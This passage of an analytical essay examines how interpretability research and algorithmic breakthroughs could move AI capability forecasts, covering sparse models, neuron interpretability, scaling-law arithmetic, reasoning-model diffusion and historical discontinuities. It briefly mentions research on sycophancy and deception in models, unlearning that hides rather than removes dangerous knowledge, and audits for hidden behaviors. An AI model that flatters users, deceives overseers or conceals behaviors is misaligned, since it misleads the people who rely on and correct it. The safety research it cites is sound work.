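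In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm traced extreme values inside Transformers to attention heads that training had pushed to output almost nothing, and added a gate that made this easier. They wanted to compress models, which is difficult when a few internal values are very large. Understanding the cause of these values had therefore led to a similar design two years earlier, but it took large-scale trial and error to show that the design also made models more capable.

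The sink does seem to matter for long texts. When Qiu and colleagues extended their models to read 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a test of long-text skills and the ordinary one scored 31.7. The two scored almost the same on texts within the length they were trained on.

### Choosing training data by looking inside the model

Developers can also use a model's internals to decide what to train it on. In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic identified "persona vectors", patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. They found each pattern by comparing the model's activity when it showed the trait with its activity when it didn't. They could then measure how strongly a set of training examples matched the sycophancy pattern, predict whether training on those examples would make the model more sycophantic, and pick out the examples responsible.

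Goodfire is pursuing the same idea. *Predictive Data Debugging* (Bergen et al., June 2026) is about revealing and shaping, before training, what a model will learn. If this works well, a developer could fix a dataset without first paying for a failed training run.

Looking inside a model can also expose a defect in a training method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Their work covers the first two steps, and someone could now look for a training method without that defect.

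The compute-equivalent gain from any of this work is hard to estimate because the work affects which behavior a model learns more than how much training it needs. Barez (2026) says in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that current methods rarely connect understanding to action, and proposes a system that would let experts in other fields request corrections without knowing how AI works.

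Still, data may be the most promising place for interpretability to improve capability, since better public datasets have helped small models more than better recipes have. A method that could predict which pages would improve a model the most might be very valuable. It would have to beat the obvious alternative of training small models on different datasets and seeing which one scores highest.

### How much researchers understand so far

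How much interpretability can improve network design depends partly on how much of a network people can understand. For years the main obstacle was that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron for several unrelated concepts. Researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

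The separation loses a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting the best sparse autoencoder of the time at just one layer usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. What the autoencoder did capture is also in some doubt, because sparse autoencoders can find features that look meaningful even in networks with random parameters.

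OpenAI tried training networks that are simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers on Python code with nearly all of their weights (the numbers that connect one part of a network to another) set to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining part, or circuit, was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark had nine connections.

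One of these circuits revealed a defect. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averaged a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute this signal, and they found that the model did close long nested lists wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so studying the sparse model had taught the researchers something about ordinary ones. They didn't redesign either kind of model, so they didn't complete the third and fourth steps.

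A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an equally capable ordinary one. This loss of two to three orders of magnitude is a third to a half of the distance in the illustrative baseline. Gao and colleagues think sparse networks of this kind will probably never approach the efficiency of ordinary ones, and they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests either extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models or finding more efficient ways to train for interpretability.

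A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, which wasn't true of ordinary models.

Ordinary models may be easier to understand at the level of neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known confusing neurons. The paper estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Three years earlier, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only 1.7% of neurons in an older model.

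Cammarata's work on InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, bears more directly on design. When researchers first studied the network, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata kept the network's size and data the same but retrained it with ordinary improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

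Here the better design came before the understanding. If confusing neurons are a symptom of poor learning, researchers could search for them in today's models to find the parts that need fixing. This would be a general way to diagnose defects, and it would take few resources. But engineers had found all of the fixes for InceptionV1 without this method, and if modern language models are already as clean as Cammarata thinks, there may be few defects of this kind left to find.

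Other results from November 2026 mostly support Cammarata on language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron adds the name "John" in texts about password cracking, for the program John the Ripper, and in texts about the Gospels, for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, this neuron would seem to mix unrelated topics. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

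In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much a larger Qwen model depends on its strongest neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in its experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this test is fairly easy. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

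Most of a good model's loss is the scaling law's floor, E, so a 2.9% rise in total loss is a much larger rise in the part above the floor. With the constants DeepMind fitted in a 2022 study, its largest model in that study has a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is the floor. A 2.9% rise adds about 0.056, which makes the error above the floor 23% larger. Training with just over a quarter of the compute would raise the loss by the same amount. The Qwen model has different constants, so this is only a rough guide, but even the weak activations seem to matter for performance.

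Larger models may also be harder to understand in full. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for each token if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron has a clear function, a researcher would have to follow many more of them to explain one prediction by the largest model.

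Leading companies' private models might differ from all of these. testingthewaters (2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*) thinks at least some of Goodfire's results would carry over to them, but nobody outside the companies can check.

### What interpretability teams are working on

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from seeking a complete understanding of networks, so they probably don't expect to reach one soon. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has shifted toward work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith and colleagues had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision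 for Interpretability*.

Neither team has necessarily given up on the science. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Recent Claude models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less, and the company needs to investigate cases where its models have misbehaved. But these priorities don't include designing more efficient models, so any progress toward that would be a side effect.

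Commercial interest slightly supports the opposite view. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. A company could want that research for safety, product reliability or better designs, so the interest alone is weak evidence about timelines.

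### Whether deliberate design can compete with trial and error

Chris Olah, who helped found the field of interpretability and now leads Anthropic's research on it, argued in 2019 that deliberate design faces strong competition from ordinary machine learning and from automated searches for better architectures. He thought interpretability would have to improve enormously before designs based on it could compete, so he expected it to help people understand and control AI well before it made AI more capable.

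Olah's best example of a capability success at the time was modest. Networks that generate images often produced faint checkerboard patterns. Olah and two colleagues traced these to a step that enlarged the image unevenly, and replaced that step with a smoother one. Olah noted that the change did more to make the networks behave as intended than to raise their benchmark scores.

Seven years later, the competition is stronger. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, checked its scores and tried again. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't improve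 the results.

These agents were improving safety scores rather than training efficiency, and the experiment didn't include a team that relied on interpretability. But it shows that automated trial and error is hard to beat when experiments are short and success is easy to measure. Understanding should be more valuable when experiments are too expensive to try a thousand variations, as with frontier training runs.

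In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, supported interpretability research but warned that a real understanding of AI systems could also show people how to build more capable ones. He wanted researchers to keep their findings private if they reached that point.

Olah and Soares don't really contradict each other, since Olah described the order in which benefits would arrive and Soares described a later stage. The public evidence so far fits Olah's order, but it would look much the same if a company had already found a large gain from understanding networks and kept it secret, either for Soares's reason or to stay ahead of competitors.

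A more general objection comes from Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into their systems, and that simpler methods that made better use of growing compute then outperformed those systems. Someone who understood how a network handles grammar might build a grammar module, but Sutton's history suggests that a larger network without one would soon do better.

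Potts replies that designs based on interpretability don't have to add human knowledge. The first Transformers marked each token with its position in the text. This worked badly for long texts, and more compute alone wouldn't have fixed the problem. By studying what the models had learned, researchers found better ways to represent position, which helped make today's very long contexts possible.

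This is a good answer for repairs that remove an obstacle and leave the network free to learn. The attention gate is one of these repairs, because the network learns what to block. Sutton's argument is more convincing against designs that force a network to work in a way people find easy to follow. The sparse models show that this can be a large disadvantage, at least when the constraint is as strict as theirs. A milder change that Anthropic tested in 2022 raised the share of neurons with a clear interpretation from 35% to 60% without hurting performance, though it may have made other concepts harder to find.

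### How to tell when interpretability is mature

People can disagree for years about whether "mature interpretability" has been achieved, yet forecasters sometimes treat it as an event that will transform AI research. Tests that interpretability research could fail would help. The thresholds below are arbitrary, and others would work too.

| Test | What would count as passing | Closest result so far |
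|---|---|---|
| Replace a model's neurons with their written explanations | The model still performs like one trained with at least half the compute | Descriptions recover 73% of the repairable damage from switching off a neuron |
| Predict which of several untried changes will help | The ranking is right before anyone trains a model | Gao and colleagues predicted a failure from a circuit, but not a gain |
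| Compete with automated trial and error | Better results from the same compute and time | No direct comparison |
| Scale up the resulting design | The gain holds or grows when compute rises 100-fold | The attention gate held up with about nine times as much text |

The first test is Bushnaq's idea of measuring an explanation by the compute it loses. This helps catch explanations that sound right but leave out much of what makes a model good. Tigges and colleagues simulated individual neurons. Replacing all of them at once would be much harder, because small errors in one layer would affect every later layer.

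The second and third tests matter more for timelines than the first. Researchers could pass the first and understand a network almost perfectly without learning how to improve it, much as a biologist can describe an eye in detail without being able to design a better one. They could also fail the first and still find a valuable defect, as Zeiler and Fergus did with only a little understanding of their network.

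### A jump, faster drift or better reliability

In the illustrative baseline, a jump is a 27-fold gain within a year. Fixing many small defects would rarely add up to that. If each repair gave a 15% gain, as the attention gate did in the smaller model, a jump would take about 24 repairs, even if their effects multiplied fully. The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the effects would not multiply fully.

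A jump would more likely come from fixing one deep defect, such as something that makes all current models learn slowly from text. The fix might change an exponent in the scaling law, so that the gain grew with compute as the Transformer's did. Nothing rules this out, but researchers didn't find any of the largest past gains by looking inside networks. The Transformer's designers wanted a network that could process all of a text's tokens at once during training, Chinchilla scaling came from comparing hundreds of training runs, and reasoning models came from rewarding good answers.

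Another reason to doubt that interpretability will soon close the gap in sample efficiency is that most of the research describes what a network computes after training, while sample efficiency depends on how it learns. Cammarata has begun to study how networks learn by watching neurons change. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". Goodfire also lists a June 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues on why larger models learn more. Such work seems more likely than a complete map of a trained model to reveal a better way to learn, but it has barely started.

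It is easier to imagine a better understanding of networks speeding up steady progress than causing a sudden jump. Researchers who know why a design works can skip some experiments. For example, Qiu and colleagues found that the gate helps by separating two linear steps. This explains why a gate placed after both steps did almost nothing, so researchers don't need to test more gates there. Understanding could also prevent failed training runs and help developers choose data. These gains would raise the steady rate of progress, and a forecaster would see a somewhat steeper trend.

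Better reliability is the most likely result of understanding networks, since most recent work already aims at it. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons can steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods, and that they help an auditor uncover hidden behaviors. Neurons can also detect harmful text without training, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

Better reliability could still bring some milestones forward. The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on a model's 80% time horizon, which can stay short because of occasional foolish mistakes even when the model has all the skills it needs. Removing a few common causes of failure would lengthen the horizon without changing pretraining loss. The improvement would appear in a forecast based on time horizons as soon as METR tested the model, but might not appear at all in one based on effective compute.

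## How a breakthrough changes the forecast date

To work out how far a breakthrough moves a date, a forecaster has to decide which part of the calculation it changes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write the calculation as

Y = F(A × C)

Y is METR's 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is software efficiency. The function F converts effective compute, A × C, into ability. A breakthrough can raise A once by a fixed factor, raise A by a factor that grows with C, make A grow faster every year, or change F so that a capability needs less effective compute.

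The table applies one example of each to the illustrative baseline and to a version in which compute grows only 1.5-fold a year. The sizes are arbitrary, so the table doesn't show which effect is usually largest.

| Breakthrough (illustrative) | Years to the requirement, compute growing 4-fold a year | Years to the requirement, compute growing 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| Efficiency rises 100-fold once | 3.7 (saves 1.9) | 6.1 (saves 3.1) |
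| Efficiency rises tenfold now, and further as compute grows | 4.1 (saves 1.5) | 7.2 (saves 2.0) |
| Efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold | 4.3 (saves 1.2) | 6.3 (saves 2.9) |
| The requirement falls by two orders of magnitude | 3.7 (saves 1.9) | 6.1 (saves 3.1) |

### A one-time multiplier

A hundredfold gain covers two of the baseline's six orders of magnitude. Effective compute grows by 1.08 orders a year, so the gain saves 2 / 1.08, or 1.9 years. It would save the same amount of time if the requirement were 12 orders away. The time saved depends on how fast effective compute would have grown without the breakthrough. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow by 0.65 orders a year, and the same gain would save 3.1 years. A breakthrough therefore saves more time if shortages of chips, money or power slow the growth of compute.

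The slower version may still be too optimistic, because it assumes that software efficiency keeps tripling while compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute, so in their model growth in both slows together. If we apply that assumption to the baseline, software efficiency grows only 1.4-fold a year, the requirement is met in 19 years, and a hundredfold gain brings that date forward by 6.3 years.

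Whitfill and colleagues used the model to project what would happen if OpenAI's computing budget grew as the company expected, with growth slowing from about 2028. AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay at 80% reliability would be seven years. But the main version of the model treats compute as the only limit on research, so it rules out AI speeding up progress by doing researchers' work. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests this is already happening to some extent, so the model probably overstates the delays.

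The size of a multiplier also depends on the task. The tenfold estimate for reasoning models comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on a test of difficult science questions. Similar estimates for Anthropic's Claude ranged from no gain to a hundredfold gain, and about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch checked showed essentially no improvement. In the baseline, a ninefold gain brings the forecast date forward by about 11 months, but the date wouldn't change for a task that reasoning doesn't help.

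### A gain that grows with compute

For a scale-dependent gain, a forecaster needs a formula instead of a single number. Suppose a new method breaks even with the old one at 10^22 operations, and its advantage grows as the fourth root of the compute spent on it:

gain = (C / 10^22)^(1/4)

If today's training runs use 10^26 operations, compute is 10,000 times the break-even level, and the method gives a tenfold gain now, because the fourth root of 10,000 is 10. A fixed tenfold gain would bring the forecast date forward by 0.9 years. But this gain also grows by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year as compute quadruples annually, so effective compute grows by 1.23 orders a year and covers the remaining five orders in 4.1 years. By then, the gain is about 41-fold.

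This is a fairly mild example. When compute rises tenfold, the gain rises 1.8-fold, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose about 2.4-fold.

Small experiments can badly mislead researchers about such a method. At 10^20 operations, it needs about three times as much compute as the old one, so a researcher who tests ideas only at small scale would probably drop it. Gundlach and colleagues say that methods like this may exist and conclude that researchers have to test how an improvement changes with scale.

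As training runs grow, these methods also become easier to notice. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organization Forethought, points out that even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM today. In the example, a developer who found the method three years from now would get a 28-fold gain at once, which would count as a jump, although finding the same method today would not. The requirement would be met in 4.1 years either way, because the gain depends on the developer's compute, not on how long the method has been known.

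Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the main ingredient of reasoning models, may also depend on scale. A model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from, so the method works poorly on weak models. Forethought thinks strong scale-dependence is rather likely but finds no conclusive evidence. Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering the training data helped small runs but hurt performance once there was enough compute.

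### A faster yearly rate

If software efficiency grew sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, the baseline would take 4.3 years, which saves less time than the hundredfold jump. But a faster rate saves more time the further away the requirement is, and it saves more than the jump once the requirement is more than about nine orders of magnitude away. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) makes the same point about time horizons, where distant forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling time than to a constant factor.

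A faster rate brings the date forward that much only if it lasts. If efficiency grew sixfold a year for two years and then returned to threefold, the total extra gain would be only fourfold and save about seven months. The METR paper raised the possibility that training models in 2024 and 2025 to act as agents gave a one-time boost from easy improvements, though METR thought a lasting acceleration more likely.

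We can't tell from one impressive model which of these has happened. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several explanations for a Claude model that scored above the trend. Anthropic might have been catching up with competitors, or it might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Extra compute would bring later gains forward without making later models improve any faster.

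Data from more models suggest that reasoning training both caused a jump in AI capabilities and made them improve faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later models. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't give a precise growth rate.

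The fourth measure, which comes from a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three measures lean toward mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. A forecaster who applied the steeper line to every kind of work would assume that the gain carries over to tasks that are harder to check.

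### A lower requirement

Lowering the compute requirement a hundredfold saves 1.9 years, the same as a hundredfold gain in efficiency. However, higher efficiency brings every compute-limited milestone closer, while a lower requirement helps only with the capabilities that needed whatever was missing.

Preserving GPT-6 Astra's earlier reasoning, for example, sharply raised its score on ARC-AGI-3 without further training. For tasks like these, better memory reduced how much training a model needed. A forecast that tracks only effective compute would have missed this. In the extreme case, a discovery of this kind could remove all six orders of magnitude in the baseline's distance, and the date would then depend only on how long developers took to use it.

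Forecasters also lower their requirements when they change their minds about what is needed, even if AI has become no easier to build. Kokotajlo did this when he cut the required time horizon from three years to one. The cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months if the horizon doubles every four months.

### When data is the limit

A gain in sample efficiency works like a gain in compute only while there is enough data. If a new method makes each token as useful as s tokens without extra computation, the data term in the scaling law becomes B/(sD)^b. The old method would need to train on s times as much text to reach the same value. That would take s times as much compute, so the compute-equivalent gain is s. In the baseline, a thousandfold gain would move the forecast date 2.8 years earlier.

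If the method needs k times as much computation for each token, the compute-equivalent gain is only s/k. The Slowrun method q0 needs about seven times as much compute as training on fresh text, so its compute-equivalent gain is about one-seventh.

Suppose a task takes a million examples to learn and only a thousand exist. A bigger model shrinks the size term, A/N^a, but not the data term. With DeepMind's constants, no model that reads a billion tokens once can reach a loss below 2.93, however large it is. A tenfold gain in sample efficiency lowers that limit to 2.34. The compute-equivalent gain is then undefined, because no amount of compute would let the old method reach the same loss.

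Using extra compute for repeated passes and ensembles has reduced the data needed by a factor of about 10, and by a factor of 17.5 in the mathematics experiment by Kim and colleagues. If those savings carried over, a thousand examples would be as useful as 10,000 to 17,500 are now, which is still less than 2% of what the task needs. A thousandfold gain in sample efficiency would be enough.

A task that needs both compute and data becomes feasible only once both are available. Suppose the task has the baseline's compute requirement and the number of usable examples doubles every year. Enough compute would be available in 5.6 years, but enough data would take 10. A hundredfold gain in compute efficiency would therefore not change the date. A hundredfold gain in sample efficiency would cut the data requirement to 10,000 examples, which would be available in 3.3 years. Compute would then be the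 limit, and the date would move from 10 years to 5.6, or to 3.7 if the method also reduced the compute requirement.

For many kinds of work, the number of usable examples may be close to zero. Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that the internet is full of descriptions of jobs such as raising money for a company but contains almost no record of anyone doing them step by step. Even an enormous gain in sample efficiency doesn't help if there are no examples to learn from. Programming is an exception because the code itself is the work. Reed concludes that AI companies will have to collect the data by deploying their models throughout the economy.

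This is a strong objection to expecting a better learner to master every job inside a data center, but it is weaker once the learner is at work. There it can pick up examples by doing the job, as a new employee does. At 100 useful examples a day, an AI would take 27 years to collect a million and 10 days to collect a thousand. A thousand copies that shared what they learned could also collect a million in 10 days, but few customers would want a thousand incompetent copies practicing on their business. Reed doubts that a company could develop a better learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. The recent results on unfamiliar board games and puzzles suggest that developers can make at least some progress toward one with artificial problems.

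Most of the formal forecasts describe progress limited by compute. Epoch's Direct Approach assumes that developers can increase the amount of text along with model size, and the AI Futures Model assumes that data keeps pace with algorithms. These assumptions are fairly reasonable for the Automated Coder, since programs are plentiful and a computer can check many of them, but much less reasonable for AI that beats top experts at virtually every task. A jump in sample efficiency should therefore bring forward the date for expert-beating AI more than the date for the Automated Coder, while a jump in compute efficiency alone might move only the Automated Coder date.

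Very large compute-equivalent gains need careful interpretation for the same reason. Epoch AI notes that they can correspond to a training run nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text for a run many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

### From discovery to use

A breakthrough doesn't affect the date until someone has tested it at scale, trained a large model with it and created any data it needs. The spread of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a computer checks the model's answers, shows how long this can take.

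OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* publicly introduced o1 on September 12, 2024. o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI described the training as "highly data-efficient" and said the constraints on scaling it up were quite different from those of pretraining. One likely reason is that a model can practice on a problem many times if a computer can check each attempt, so compute replaces some of the human examples.

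Competitors followed within months. The scores below come from Epoch AI's capability index.

| Release date | Model | Months after o1's first release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 0 | 136.6 |
| December 17, 2024 | o1, full version (OpenAI) | 3 | 142.7 |
| January 20, 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek) | 4 | 139.7 |
| February 24, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 5 | 141.8 |
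| March 31, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 7 | 144.6 |
| April 16, 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 7 | 147.1 |

The delay before the first release is harder to measure. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, which would mean 9 to 20 months of private work. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project* describes a method OpenAI published in May 2023 for training a second model to check each step of a solution. That work was related, but it isn't clear when OpenAI found the method behind o1.

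Copying was quick partly because developers could add the new training to models they already had. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate by Epoch's Ege Erdil that R1's reinforcement learning cost around $1 million, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* reports that DeepSeek's own figure for turning its base model into R1 was only $294,000. A new architecture would usually take longer to copy, because developers would have to repeat pretraining. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests about three months for a new training run, plus the time needed to find out what works. It also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months.

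The first reasoning models used only a small part of what reasoning training could do. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* reports that o3 used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as o1, which had come out four months earlier. R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 operations, while the largest training runs of the time took over 10^26. If compute for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every four months, it would catch up with the largest runs in about 11 months, even though those were growing fourfold a year.

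Developers spent 2025 closing that gap. In a review of the year, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy wrote that this kind of training had become a major new stage in building a language model, had used up compute that companies had meant for pretraining, and accounted for most of the year's progress in capabilities. So the full effect came more than a year after the first release, and perhaps later at Anthropic, if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic accelerated in late 2025.

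Epoch expected that progress might slow once reasoning training had caught up. Ord argues similarly in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the impressive gains came from starting at a very low base, and that further scale-ups of that size will soon be impractical. The slowdown hadn't appeared by spring 2026. The best score on Epoch's index rose by 14.7 points between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro a year later, slightly more than the average of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Better data, longer reasoning or AI's help with research might have made up for slower growth in compute.

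Building the training data can add further delay. Developers need many difficult problems with reliable ways to check the answers, and Epoch warned that these might run short. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that makes training environments, as saying that each one takes an engineer a week to build. At 50 working weeks a year, a thousand environments would take 20 engineer-years, and a million would take 20,000. Large teams can share the work, but a method that needed a thousandth as many environments would make this stage much shorter.

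How much a delay matters depends on how far away the capability is. Suppose it takes 18 months to go from discovering a hundredfold gain to having a large model that uses it. In the baseline, the gain saves the full 1.9 years if someone finds it within the next 2.2 years. If someone finds it three years from now, the model is ready 4.5 years from now, and the saving shrinks to 1.1 years. A discovery more than 4.1 years from now comes too late to move the forecast date.

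Undiscovered methods matter much less to people with very short timelines. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so a method nobody has found yet would have little time to bring that date forward unless AI also shortened testing and training. A method that a company is already testing privately could still matter a great deal.

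## How often large jumps happen

A discovery can bring a forecast date forward only if it comes fairly soon, so forecasters need some idea of how often large jumps happen. AI software has had perhaps two such jumps since 2012, which is a very small sample. Other technologies provide more examples, but they may not resemble AI.

### Jumps in other technologies

The research group AI Impacts studied 38 trends in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), such as the height of the tallest structures and the power of explosives. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group gathered about 90 suggestions, partly by offering a reward, of technologies that might have advanced suddenly, and studied some of those for which it could find data.

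AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units, had been rising by 2 units a year, and reached 800 five years later. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only five, so the new record came 95 years early. It counted anything more than ten years early as a discontinuity and anything more than a hundred years early as a large one. It called a discontinuity "robust" if, in its judgment, the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke from it.

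The researchers found 88 discontinuities in 20 of the 38 trends, and 39 of these were large. One invention can break several records, so the 88 came from 63 events. Ten of those events caused a discontinuity that was both large and robust. For example, nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of short messages about 2,000 years ahead.

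Trends averaged one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years. The modern rate is probably higher, since most of the discontinuities came after 1800. But AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

The results also depend on the choice of curve and measure. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the Great Eastern, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. The ship was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that fitted the earlier ships better. It also lost money for years, which shows that a technology can jump on one measure without becoming much more useful.

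We can't apply these rates directly to AI, because software efficiency grows so quickly. In the illustrative baseline, ten years of progress is a 59,000-fold gain, and no single discovery in AI has come close to that. If the drift is only 1.57-fold a year, the ten-year gain is 91-fold, not far above the 77-fold estimate for the Transformer at 2017 budgets. A jump worth only several years of progress is much easier to achieve than any jump AI Impacts counted.

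AI Impacts found no discontinuity in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, but Grace mentions one point that was four years ahead of the trend. That point might count as a jump by the looser standard, which would make one jump in 34 years. AI Impacts also found no discontinuity from AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous by winning an image-recognition contest in 2012, but it had only two earlier years of contest results for comparison.

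Some kinds of trend jump more often than others. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its main job averaged about 0.3 each. One possible reason is that people work hardest on a product's main job, which leaves fewer easy gains to find all at once. AI companies work very hard on software efficiency, so it may belong with the smoother trends.

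Grace also noticed that the growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, a superconductor discovered in 1987 worked at a temperature 140 years ahead of the trend. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a jump would often mark the start of faster progress, as seems to have happened with reasoning models.

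### Whether weaker versions come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that the most powerful AI will probably not appear suddenly. He reasoned that a slightly worse version would be easier to build and have almost as much impact. Someone will probably build that version first, so it will already have changed the world by the time the stronger one arrives. Christiano expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He thought history mostly supported his argument, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

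Applied to sample efficiency, Christiano's argument suggests that AI will need a tenth of today's data, and then a hundredth, before it needs only a thousandth. But he was writing about AI's effects on the world, which could still grow gradually after a jump in software efficiency if the new method took years to spread, or if the first systems to use it were too small to matter much.

Human evolution is the usual counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, yet they have nothing like our technology. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science, whereas developers deliberately make AI more useful, so they should produce less capable but still useful AI systems along the way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed in a 2021 debate. He argued that whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly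 small change to the brain's design made people capable in many new areas at once, so AI developers might come across a similar change.

Yudkowsky also argued that many technologies achieve little until they cross a threshold. A nuclear reactor that can't quite sustain a chain reaction produces hardly any power, even if it is almost identical to one that can.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a good example of a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' airplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of the decade, but it could fly only a short distance. Airplanes then got faster, but they didn't affect the speed record for crossing the ocean until 1919, when one could fly far enough. It crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner, which put the record 351 years ahead of its trend in a single jump.

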